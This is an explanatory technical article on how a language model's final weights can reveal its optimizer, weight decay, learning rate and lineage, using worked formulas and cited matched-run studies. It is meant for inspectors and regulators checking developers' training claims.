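# What a neural network's final weights reveal about how it was trained

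## How training works and what it means for weights to reveal it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a language model, the function takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training, a computer starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps until the function does its job well. The developer may publish the final weights, sell them or give them to an inspector, but usually doesn't share the training logs, the data or the intermediate copies of the weights. Someone who has only the final weights must work backward from them to infer how the network was trained.

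Several groups have reason to infer a model's training from its weights. A regulator may want to know whether a developer trained a model from scratch, as declared, or built it on someone else's. Parties to an agreement that limits some kind of training would like to check each other's compliance without relying on the other side's records. Copyright holders want to know whether their books or articles were in the training data. A developer may suspect that a rival's model descends from its own weights or learned by imitating its outputs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) frames the general questions as "What model is this?" and how it has been modified since release. It also discusses proof of training, which uses cryptographic records to verify how a model was produced. This requires the developer's cooperation, whereas traces in the weights may exist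 without it.

### The training step

Training needs a score for how badly the network is doing, and this score is the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. The gradient, written G, lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A training step computes the gradient on a small random batch of data and moves each weight the other way. The rule that turns gradients into weight changes is the optimizer, and the plainest one is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

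W ← W − ηG

W stands for the weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a single weight w is 3 and the loss is (w − 1)², the gradient is 4, so with η = 0.1 the weight moves to 2.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. A real training run can update billions of weights at each step, over many thousands of steps.

Adam, the default for language models over the past decade, keeps two running averages for every weight: M, of recent gradients, and V, of their squares. With M′ and V′ for the same averages corrected for having started at zero, and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, give the rule as

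W ← W − η · M′ / (√V′ + ε)

The division cancels the scale of the gradient. A weight whose gradient stays at 0.001 and one whose gradient stays at 10 both move by about η per step. Under SGD, the second would move ten thousand times as far as the first.

Most recipes add weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero with strength λ. The older way of doing this adds λ‖W‖²/2 to the loss, so that large weights count as an error. Under SGD that amounts to shrinking every weight by the factor 1 − ηλ at each step. Under Adam it does not, because the extra term goes through the division along with everything else, and weights with a history of large gradients then decay less. AdamW takes the decay out of the division:

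W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η · M′ / (√V′ + ε)

Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced, treats a weight matrix as a matrix and not as a bag of separate numbers. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different directions, and its singular values list those strengths. Muon keeps a running sum B of recent gradients, factors it as B = PSQᵀ, where P and Q hold the directions and S the singular values, and throws S away. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the version now common in large language models is

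W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η · ρ√max(m, n) · PQᵀ

If B has singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, the step has three equal singular values along the same directions. The constant ρ scales the step to match the typical size of AdamW's, so the same learning rate can be used for both. *MeqMuon* (2026) gives ρ as 0.2 for Kimi K2 and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4.

Developers use Muon only for the matrices inside the network, and train the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the normalization weights and often the output layer with AdamW. Two optimizers can therefore have trained a single model, so an examiner has to identify the optimizer separately for each matrix.

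### Schedules, pretraining and fine-tuning

The learning-rate schedule describes how the learning rate changes over a run. The rate usually climbs during a short warmup and then falls along a cosine curve. A common alternative, warmup-stable-decay, holds it constant for a long stretch before lowering it. Because η multiplies λ in the formulas above, the schedule also affects the strength of weight decay. At η = 0.0002 and λ = 0.1, weight decay shrinks each weight by two parts in 100,000 per step, so a weight that received no gradient would lose 63% of its size in 50,000 such steps.

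Those are realistic values. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, collected the published recipes of three large open models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All three used Muon with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate that ended at a tenth of its peak. The peak was 0.00025 for GLM-4.5 and 0.0002 for the other two. Developers' settings have nearly converged, which makes it hard to tell developers apart by them.

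The runs Apte describes are pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token on a vast body of text, such as the 15.5 trillion tokens used for Kimi K2 or the 32 trillion used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose such as following instructions. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that a model with a trillion weights takes about 2 terabytes of storage, while the data for a fine-tune may take less than one gigabyte. The model that fine-tuning starts from is the base model, and a model's lineage is the chain of earlier models from which its weights descend.

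A training history consists of the random seed (which fixes the starting weights and the shuffling), the data and its order, the optimizer and its settings, and any base model. Anyone with all of that and identical arithmetic could recompute the final weights exactly. No comparable procedure recovers the history from the weights, so an outsider has to infer it from evidence.

### Marks and likelihood ratios

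A mark is any measurable property of the final weights, or of the model's behaviour, that is more likely under one training history than under another. The likelihood ratio is the mark's probability under the first history divided by its probability under the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers train 100 networks under history A and 100 under history B, and find a certain bump in the singular-value spectrum of 90 of the A networks and 5 of the B networks. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so finding the bump in a network of unknown origin is evidence for history A over history B.

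Whether the network probably has history A also depends on how common A was to begin with. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by 18. If A and B started out equally likely, the odds become 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If only one network in a hundred has history A, the odds go from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%, and the network still more likely has history B. Forensic scientists call the mistake of treating 18 as the odds that the network has history A the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, suggests wording for reports that warns courts against it.

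The ratio also compares only A and B. If some history C produces the bump in 85% of networks, the ratio of A to C is barely above 1, so the bump does little to separate them even though the ratio of A to B is 18. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), says that a finding's value can't be assessed without at least one alternative, and warns practitioners not to pick the alternative that makes the ratio largest. An examiner of neural networks might be tempted to do this by comparing Muon with plain SGD. A mark that separates those two may have an enormous ratio, but given the recipes used for large language models, the examiner has to choose between Muon and AdamW.

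The 5% has to be estimated by training networks, which is expensive, so the sample may be small. If the estimate comes from one network out of twenty, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, and the ratio could be anything from under 4 to about 700. Ratios from several marks can be multiplied only when the marks are independent under each history. The overall size of a weight matrix and its largest singular value both respond to weight decay, so treating them as independent evidence would overstate the case.

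### What the examiner holds

What an outsider can measure depends on access, which comes in three grades.

An examiner who has only the final weights can run the model on any input and compute anything from the weights, but has no record of their initial values.

In the weights-plus-comparison setting, an investigator also has a base model or a set of candidate training data. Subtracting the base weights from the final weights isolates what fine-tuning changed. *WARP* (2026) states that for the vast majority of released models, an outsider can get the base and final weights but no record of the training between them. Some methods assume more information. Morris and colleagues treat the optimizer and the number of training steps as known. This is reasonable for their purpose, but success under that assumption doesn't show that anyone could have recovered the optimizer.

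An examiner who can only query a model can study its outputs but cannot measure the norms or spectra of its weights. The outputs can still carry traces of its training. *TokenPrint* (2026), for example, builds a fingerprint from the outputs of 250 runs of each model and can compare models that share no weights.

Access limits what an examiner can measure, but some settings can't be recovered even with full access. In the Muon formula, η, λ and ρ appear only in the products ηλ and ηρ. A run with η = 0.0002, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2 therefore updates a Muon-trained matrix in the same way as a run with η = 0.0004, λ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, and both end with the same weights. From that matrix, an examiner could learn at most the two products, and therefore the ratio of ρ to λ, but not the individual values of the three settings.

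So it matters whether a method identifies a setting exactly, finds only a ratio or product of settings, or narrows the setting to a family, such as showing that the optimizer was Adam or AdamW but not which one. A partial answer can be enough, since refuting a declaration of "SGD, from scratch" doesn't require the exact value of λ.

### Changing the weights without changing the network

Some marks of training can be erased without further training, by a function-preserving transformation, which changes the weights but leaves every output of the network the same. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden neurons, A and B. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the products, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by its neuron's outgoing weight.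 Doubling A's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged, because A's result doubles and is then multiplied by half the weight.

| | Original | After rescaling A |
|---|---|---|
| A: incoming weights | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| A: outgoing weight | 4 | 2 |
| B: incoming weights | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B: outgoing weight | 1 | 1 |
| Output for input (3, 1) | 8 + 7 = 15 | 8 + 7 = 15 |
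| Output for input (1, 3) | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Sum of squared weights | 24 | 18 |
| Singular values of the incoming matrix | 2.30 and 1.30 | 3 and 2 |

The outputs agree for every input because doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, and the halved outgoing weight cancels that. Any positive factor works, and each neuron can have its own. But the sum of squared weights, which weight decay pushes down, has dropped by a quarter, and the singular values have changed too. Estimating the strength of weight decay from either the sum or the singular values would therefore give different answers for the same function.

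Whether weights can be rescaled without changing a network's output depends on the architecture. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. Swapping two neurons together with their weights works for any activation function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue many more cases in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, each attention head (the part that decides which earlier tokens to draw on) multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix, so scaling one by c and the other by 1/c does not change the output.

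Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that routine methods for compressing a model shift scale between layers in the same way, so an honest developer may also disturb a mark by accident. Kim also found that eight public models were already close to balance, needing factors only between 0.837 and 1.077 to even out the paired matrices. A head with its queries scaled up tenfold would look odd by comparison.

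Rescaling leaves other quantities unchanged. For neuron A, the length of the incoming weight vector times the outgoing weight is 5.66 both before and after. No function-preserving transformation affects marks in the model's outputs, because such transformations by definition leave the outputs unchanged.

### What removal costs

For a developer who wants to hide something, the useful way to sort marks is by the cheapest means of getting rid of them.

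- **Arithmetic on the weights.** Rescaling, reordering or rounding the numbers in the file. This takes no training data and very little computing, and when the transformation preserves the function the model loses nothing.
- **Further training at a small fraction of the original cost.** One per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining would be 320 billion tokens, a real expense but a minor one beside the run it disguises. The model may get slightly better or worse on the way.
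- **Training again.** The mark goes only if the developer repeats something close to the whole run under a different history.

Marks are listed by the easiest way anyone has found so far to remove them, so later work can move a mark up the list but not down. Marks that only retraining can remove are the most useful to an inspector. A developer who declared AdamW but used Muon would have to retrain with AdamW to remove such a mark, and the resulting model would match the declaration.

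## What weight decay and the learning rate leave behind: the theory

Weight decay and the learning rate act on the weights at every training step, so they are natural settings to try to infer from a finished network. We can use the update rules to predict how both settings affect the size of the weights, the balance between neighbouring layers, and the curvature of the loss where training stopped. We can then measure these properties and try to work back to the settings. This usually gives a ratio or product of settings, and some of the predictions can't be used without the training data.

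### Where the size of the weights settles

The norm of a weight vector w, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before one of them by 2 or 10 often leaves the output unchanged. Weights with this property are called scale-invariant. Their norm doesn't affect the loss, so it depends mostly on the optimizer.

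Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, work out where the norm ends up under AdamW. They assume that the randomness of small batches dominates the gradient, so that each step points in a nearly random direction. A random step in thousands of dimensions is almost at a right angle to w, and by Pythagoras's theorem such a step makes the vector longer. Under Adam one gradient moves each entry by about η in total, whatever the gradient's scale, once momentum has spread its effect over the following steps. For a vector with C entries, the squared norm therefore grows by about η²C per step. Weight decay multiplies the vector by 1 − ηλ, which takes about 2ηλ‖w‖² off the squared norm. The two effects balance at

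‖w‖ = √(ηC / 2λ)

With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and C = 4,096, a vector's squared norm gains 0.00037 per step regardless of its length. Weight decay reduces the squared norm by 0.00006 per step for a vector of norm 1, which therefore grows, and by 0.0015 for a vector of norm 5, which shrinks. The gain and loss balance at a norm of √6.144, or about 2.48.

Halving both settings, to η = 0.00015 and λ = 0.05, gives 2.48 again, because the formula contains only their ratio. An examiner who measured 2.48 could work out that η/λ was 0.003, but could not find either value unless the developer had published the other. The typical size of a single entry is √(η/2λ), here 0.039, whatever the layer's width. If the theory applies to a network, layers of different shapes should therefore have entries of about the same size, which an examiner can check.

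SGD with momentum leaves a much less useful mark. SGD doesn't divide by the size of the gradient, so the growth of the norm depends on that size. For scale-invariant weights the gradient also gets smaller as the weights get larger. The balance becomes a fourth-root law:

‖w‖ = (ηg² / 2λ(1 − α))^(1/4)

Here α is the momentum coefficient and g is the typical size the gradient would have if w had norm 1. Raising η/λ tenfold multiplies the norm by 3.16 under AdamW but only by 1.78 under SGD. Doubling g has the same effect on the SGD norm as quadrupling η/λ. An examiner with only the weights doesn't know g, which varies with the data and from layer to layer. The norm also depends on g under Adam with the older kind of weight decay, where the decay term is divided along with the gradient, but there it grows with the cube root of η/λ instead of the fourth root.

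*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to Muon, treating gradients as pure noise. In the version with the scaling constant ρ, the squared norm is proportional to ηρ²/λ, so the norm depends on these three settings only through that combination. Momentum cancels out of the AdamW formula but affects the Muon norm through a factor that measures how similar successive steps are. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the inequality the paper proves allows that factor to lie anywhere between 1 and 19, so an examiner would have to know the coefficient and estimate the factor by simulation, as the paper does for a 100 × 100 matrix.

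### How much of the schedule the norm keeps

The norm takes time to reach its equilibrium. In the recurrence that Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi derive, the gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium value shrinks by a fraction 2ηλ per step, so about two thirds of it is gone after 1/(2ηλ) steps. For η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, that is about 16,700 steps.

When the schedule lowers the learning rate, the equilibrium norm falls, but the actual norm takes longer to approach it. At a tenth of the original rate, the waiting time is 167,000 steps, and as the rate approaches zero, the norm stops changing. The final squared norm is a weighted average of the equilibrium values along the schedule, with more weight on steps where the learning rate was high and less on steps followed by a lot of weight decay.

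The table shows the recurrence applied to a run whose norm has settled at 2.48 and whose learning rate then falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero.

| Steps spent lowering the rate | Final norm | Learning rate inferred from the norm, if λ = 0.1 is known |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.36 | 0.00027 |
| 100,000 | 1.76 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.00005 |

If the learning rate decays only briefly at the end of training, the weight norm still reflects the long constant stretch, and the rate inferred from the norm is close to the peak. After a long decay, the inferred rate matches neither the peak nor the final rate. An examiner who doesn't know the shape of the schedule can't tell from the norm alone whether a run had a low peak or a high peak and a slow decline.

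These results are derived mathematically, and experiments by Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi support parts of them. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, using SGD with momentum, and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model using AdamW, both with a constant learning rate. In the scale-invariant layers, the angle by which the weights turned per step converged to the predicted value. They also trained a small image network, ResNet-20, on a cosine schedule with three pairs of η and λ. In the runs with the higher learning rate, the weight norm climbed towards a higher value, as predicted, and late in training the weights fell out of equilibrium because they couldn't shrink as fast as the schedule required. In a translation model, λ was so low that training ended before the weights reached equilibrium.

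Those experiments start from known settings and predict the weights. Inferring unknown settings from the weights is harder, partly because real layers are often not quite scale-invariant. If the loss depends on the length of w, the part of its gradient along w acts like extra weight decay, positive or negative. In the last layer of the ResNet-50 it was negative. An examiner using the formula would recover the sum of λ and this unknown addition. If λ were 0.1 and the addition were −0.02, the estimate of η/λ would be 25% too high.

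### Tests on language models

Transformers are not exactly scale-invariant, so the theory has to be tested on them. Wen and colleagues tracked the norms of the query, key and value matrices in a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW. In all 32 layers the norms rose during warmup and fell while the learning rate declined, as the theory predicts.

They also tested the ratio more directly by comparing a run with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 to one with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The product ηλ is the same in both, so the theory predicts that the weights turn at the same speed and the training loss is the same. The ratio η/λ is four times as large in the second run, which should double the norms. The loss curves nearly overlapped, and the query and key norms in the layer they plotted were roughly twice as large in the second run. The final weights were therefore enough to tell the runs apart, which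 was hardly possible from the loss alone.

A fourfold difference in η/λ is large, though. The three published recipes that Apte collected are so alike that their equilibrium norms would differ by only 12%, which an unknown pull from the loss could easily hide. Equilibrium also takes longer to reach under such recipes. In the runs by Wen and colleagues, the timescale 1/(2ηλ) is 1,250 steps at the peak rate, compared with 25,000 steps for η = 0.0002 and λ = 0.1.

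Developers also define weight decay in two ways. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, point out that the original AdamW shrank the weights by 1 − λ at each step, whereas the default in the PyTorch library shrinks them by 1 − ηλ. Under the original convention, the same balance gives a norm of η√(C/2λ), which depends on η²/λ instead of η/λ. The decay in the worked example above would be λ = 0.1 under PyTorch's convention and λ = 0.00003 under the original. An inspector comparing a norm with a declared value has to know which convention the developer used.

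Kosson, Welborn and colleagues also trained LLaMA-style language models of different widths to compare rules for adjusting the settings as a model gets wider. The rule that worked best divides η and multiplies λ by the same factor. When the width doubles, η/λ falls to a quarter and the typical weight to half. If a developer instead keeps both settings fixed across a family of models, the typical weight stays the same. Comparing a small and a large model from the same family might therefore reveal which rule the developer followed, even if neither model's exact settings could be recovered.

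Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing, and it ends up proportional to the peak learning rate once the accumulated steps outweigh the starting weights. A vector of 4,096 entries trained for 100,000 steps at η = 0.0003 would reach a norm of about 6.1 from the steps alone. The norm now also depends on the number of steps, which the examiner would have to get from another source.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, show that the norm has little effect on the loss. They trained pairs of language models in which η/‖W‖, which they call the effective learning rate, followed the same path while η and ‖W‖ followed very different ones. In 26 comparisons, with models of up to a billion parameters and three optimizers, the average gap between the loss curves was always below 0.005. Changing only the random seed for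 the starting weights of a 124-million-parameter model produced a larger gap, 0.011. They also matched a run with λ = 0.1 using no weight decay, by adjusting only the learning rate, and the loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average.

An examiner can use the norm to distinguish training histories that look the same in the loss curve. But a developer could have reached the same performance with a quite different norm, so good performance doesn't tightly constrain the norm.

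Newer optimizers may remove this mark altogether. Hyperball, which Wen and colleagues propose, wraps around Adam or Muon and resets the norm of each attention and feed-forward matrix to its starting value after every step. The final norm then contains no information about η or λ, but it would still be a clue that training used Hyperball or something like it. With their initialization, a matrix with 4,096 rows would finish with a norm within a small fraction of a per cent of √4,096 = 64, and the norm of every other matrix would be just as close to the square root of its number of rows. AdamW or Muon with ordinary weight decay would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

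### Imbalance between neighbouring layers

The ReLU rescaling described in the previous section also leaves a mark on pairs of layers. Take a neuron with incoming weights a and outgoing weights b. Scaling a up and b down by the same factor doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has the same inner product with a as with b. If training took infinitely small steps, an idealization called gradient flow, ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² would change at the same rate, and the difference between them would keep its starting value whatever the data.

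*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) traces this law and several like it to symmetries of the network. Summing it over the neurons between two layers shows that the difference between the layers' squared norms is conserved. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) counts L − 1 such differences in a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms.

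Weight decay breaks the law by shrinking the difference to exp(−2λt) of its starting value, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. For 40,000 steps of SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, t is 4,000. A decay of λ = 0.0001 would then leave 45% of the starting difference, and λ = 0.0005 would leave 2%. Developers generally draw starting weights from standard distributions, so an examiner could estimate the starting difference from the layer shapes and solve for λt.

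Finite steps also break the law. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and outputs their product, with a target of 2 and half the squared error as the loss. At u = 3 and v = 1, the gradients are 1 for u and 3 for v, and u² − v² is 8. One step with η = 0.1 gives u = 2.9 and v = 0.7, which changes the difference to 7.92. With η = 0.01 it becomes 7.9992. In general, each step changes the difference by η² times the gap between the two squared gradients. A smaller rate needs proportionally more steps to cover the same distance, so the total drift over a run is roughly proportional to η, which agrees with what Medeiros finds for cross-entropy loss.

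The drift is in principle a mark of the learning rate, but it is hard to use because the formula of Kunin and colleagues requires the whole history of squared gradients, which someone with only the final weights doesn't have. When they tested the formula on VGG-16, an image classifier, trained with SGD at η = 0.1 for 100 epochs, the predicted curves matched the measured ones almost perfectly, but they had the gradients from the run. The gradient term became negligible only when weight decay was strong, and then the difference decayed towards zero, leaving little to measure.

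One of the related laws looks more promising. A classifier's last layer produces a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which don't change if the same amount is added to every score. Adding a constant to a whole column of that layer's weight matrix therefore has no effect on the probabilities, so the entries in each column of the gradient sum to zero. Only weight decay changes the column sums of the weights. They shrink as exp(−λt), with no term for the data or for finite steps, and Kunin and colleagues found this decay in VGG-16.

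An examiner who knew how the developer initialized the layer would also know the initial spread of the column sums, and could compare it with the final spread to get λt. With 4,096 columns, the sampling error in the spread is only about 1%. Under SGD with momentum, the comparison gives λt/(1 − α) instead, so the examiner would need to get the momentum coefficient α from another source to find λt.

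The theory covers only SGD. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a different number, so the steps in a column no longer sum to zero. Language models are trained with Adam and its relatives, so the column sums are useful only for older or smaller networks, mostly image classifiers. Anyone could also reset the sums by adding constants to the columns.

### Curvature and the learning rate

The learning rate also limits how sharply the loss can curve where training ends. Suppose the loss along one direction is sx²/2, where s is the curvature and x is the distance from the bottom. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1 and s = 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it. With s = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step ends farther away. The steps start to diverge when s exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here.

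Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained standard image networks by computing the gradient on the full dataset at each step. They measured the sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). The sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Surprisingly, training did not then diverge. The sharpness hovered around 2/η while the loss kept falling unevenly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, add that the sharpness typically finishes just below 2/η. An examiner who measured a final sharpness of 19.8 could therefore guess a learning rate of about 0.1.

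That guess needs the training data, because sharpness is a property of the loss on particular examples and not of the numbers in the weight file. Some other complications affect it:

- If η is small enough, the sharpness never gets as far as 2/η, and the measurement gives only an upper limit on η.
- Training with small batches changes the relevant quantity to batch sharpness, an average of the curvature that each batch meets along its own step, as *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains. The examiner would then need to know the batch size too.
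- Adam rescales the curvature in each direction by its running average V, which developers rarely release with the final weights.

Learning-rate decay makes the learning rate even harder to infer from the final sharpness. When the rate falls tenfold, the boundary rises tenfold, and the sharpness may follow it only part of the way before training ends. A final sharpness of 60 would be compatible with any final rate below 0.033, including zero, and would reveal little about the peak rate.

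Researchers only partly know whether large language models behave like the image networks. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a curvature measure that needs fewer than ten runs of the model over the data, and uses it to show that curvature rises during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) finds that early in pretraining the weights instead move from sharp regions towards flatter ones. Both findings can be right, since they may describe different phases of training. If so, the final curvature depends on the phase in which training stopped, which makes it a weak basis for estimating η.

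In very small networks, curvature and layer imbalance are linked. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies the two-weight network with output uv and a target y. Once uv = y, the sharpness is u² + v², so at learning rate η the final weights are stable only if u² + v² is at most 2/η. If training starts from a very unequal pair, the weights oscillate at this boundary, which reduces the imbalance u² − v². Once the sharpness has dropped far enough, the oscillation stops and the imbalance stays fixed, usually at a nonzero value. The final weights and the target are therefore enough to put a ceiling on the learning rate. With y = 1, a network that finished with an imbalance of 10 can't have trained at a constant rate above 0.196. The paper also derives the drift for two-layer ReLU networks, but it doesn't give a comparable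 ceiling for networks of realistic size.

### Solving for weight decay directly

An examiner who has the training data can estimate λ more directly. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) does this for methods that minimize a loss plus λ times a penalty on the size of the weights. At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. This gives one equation per weight, with λ as the only unknown, so a least-squares fit gives an estimate.

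Ridge regression with a single weight shows how it works. The data are x = (1, 2) and y = (2, 3), and the objective is the sum of (y − wx)² plus λw². Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

λ = (Σxy − wΣx²) / w = (8 − 5w) / w

The minimum of the objective is at w = 8/(5 + λ). If the released weight is 4/3, or about 1.333, then λ = (8 − 6.667) / 1.333 = 1, which is the value that produced the weight.

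Wang and Gong assume that the attacker knows the data and the algorithm. Across six real datasets, they estimated λ for regression methods with a relative error below one part in 10,000. They were concerned that a customer of a cloud service could train a model on a small sample of the data, recover the λ that the service had chosen at some expense, and then train on the full data with that λ for much less money. They also tested rounding the weights as a defence. In the example, rounding w to 1.3 changes the estimate of λ to 1.15. But for LASSO, a regression method with a different penalty, the error stayed around one part in 1,000 even after rounding to one decimal place.

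The method assumes that training reached the minimum. If gradient descent starts from w = 0 and stops at 1.25, the formula returns λ = 1.4. If it stops at 1.0, the formula returns 3. If it starts from above the minimum and stops at 1.4, the formula returns 0.71. Wang and Gong prove that the error grows linearly with the distance from the minimum when that distance is small. In a large network, an examiner usually doesn't know how far from the minimum training stopped, or even on which side.

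Large language models are far from meeting the condition because their training ends when the token budget runs out, not when the gradient vanishes. AdamW also applies weight decay outside the objective, so even a fully converged run would balance λw against the gradient divided by √V, and the examiner doesn't have V. Other researchers use the same kind of condition with λ known and the data unknown, which "Reconstructing training data from weights" covers.

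Normalization layers make the least-squares estimate of λ fail, and more training would not fix it. For scale-invariant weights w, the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to w, while the gradient of the penalty points along w. The two can never cancel, so the estimate is exactly zero whatever value the developer used. In those layers, weight decay is balanced by the random steps of training and not by the loss, so an examiner has to look for it in the norm of the weights. Under AdamW, the norm gives only the ratio η/λ.

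## Matched training runs: marks of the optimizer and the random seed

The formulas for the size of the weights differ between SGD, AdamW and Muon, so an examiner needs to know which optimizer trained the network to use them. The clearest evidence about this comes from matched runs, in which researchers change one ingredient, such as the optimizer, and keep the network and data the same. If the finished networks differ consistently, that ingredient leaves a mark. Identifying the optimizer of an unfamiliar network is harder because the network's size, data and settings may also affect the same measurement.

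### Why Muon's weights have flatter spectra

Apart from whatever remains of the starting weights, the final weights are the sum of all the training steps, each shrunk by the weight decay that came after it. Suppose the gradient were the same at every step, with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1. After 1,000 steps of SGD from zero, with η = 0.001 and no weight decay, the weights would also have singular values 10, 1 and 0.1. Muon makes the three singular values of each update equal, so its weights would have three equal singular values. In real training the gradient's directions drift, and the singular values of Muon's weights aren't exactly equal, but no direction grows faster just because its gradient is larger.

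Adam's effect on the spectrum is harder to predict. Its first step moves every weight by η against the sign of its gradient, so the step is η times a matrix of plus and minus ones. The table gives the singular values of the first step, in units of η, for two gradients that differ only in the sign of one entry. It omits Muon's scaling constant.

| Gradient, row by row | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
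| (3, 1), (1, 2) | 3.62 and 1.38 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (3, −1), (1, 2) | 3.19 and 2.19 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 1 and 1 |

The singular values of Adam's step are as unequal as possible for the first gradient and all equal for the second. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a one-layer model that stores facts, some of which appear in the data more often than others. Adam without its running averages learns all the facts evenly under some encodings, but under others the smallest singular value of its first step is at most a quarter of the largest. The singular values of Muon's steps are nearly equal whatever the encoding.

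Weight decay also limits how large Muon's singular values can get. One step can raise a singular value by at most ηρ√max(m, n), while weight decay lowers a singular value σ by ηλσ, so no singular value can stay above ρ√max(m, n)/λ for long. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves a limit of 1/λ for Muon without the scaling constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with ρ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 128. A larger singular value would be evidence against a declaration of Muon with those settings, but AdamW may rarely produce one. *S^2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) lists the largest singular values of nine matrices from vision models pretrained with AdamW, and the highest is 10.8.

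### Stable rank and effective rank

Researchers summarize how flat a spectrum is with one of two numbers. One is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 22/16, or about 1.4. If all four values were equal, it would be 4.

The effective rank uses all the singular values more evenly. It equals exp(−Σ p ln p), where the p are the singular values converted to shares that add up to 1. This is the number of equal shares that would be just as spread out. In the example, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the effective rank is 3.36.

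The definition of effective rank varies between papers. Wang and colleagues compute the shares from the squared singular values, which gives 2.28 for the same matrix. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, divide the squared sum of the singular values by the sum of their squares, which gives 2.91. An effective rank of 50 in one paper therefore can't serve as a threshold for a model measured in another.

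### Muon against Adam in trained networks

Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter language model on web text with ten random seeds. They measured the value and output matrices of the attention layers and the output matrices of the feed-forward layers. On effective rank and three other measures, Muon's weights were flatter than Adam's from the start of training. Muon's results barely changed from seed to seed, while Adam's varied a lot.

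With so much variation, ten Adam runs are a small sample. Even if none of them had a spectrum as flat as Muon's, the likelihood ratio for Muon over Adam could be as low as about 4. After 10,000 steps, the Muon models also had a lower loss on held-out text, 3.57 compared with 3.92 for Adam, so part of the difference in spectra could come from the Muon models having learned more by that point.

Wang and colleagues also tried mixing optimizers. With Adam on the query and key matrices and Muon on the other attention and feed-forward matrices, the loss was 3.59, almost as low as with Muon throughout. A developer could therefore mix optimizers even within the attention layers with little increase in loss. An earlier analysis by Jingyuan Liu and colleagues pooled the matrices of a mixture-of-experts model and got different results, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the pooling.

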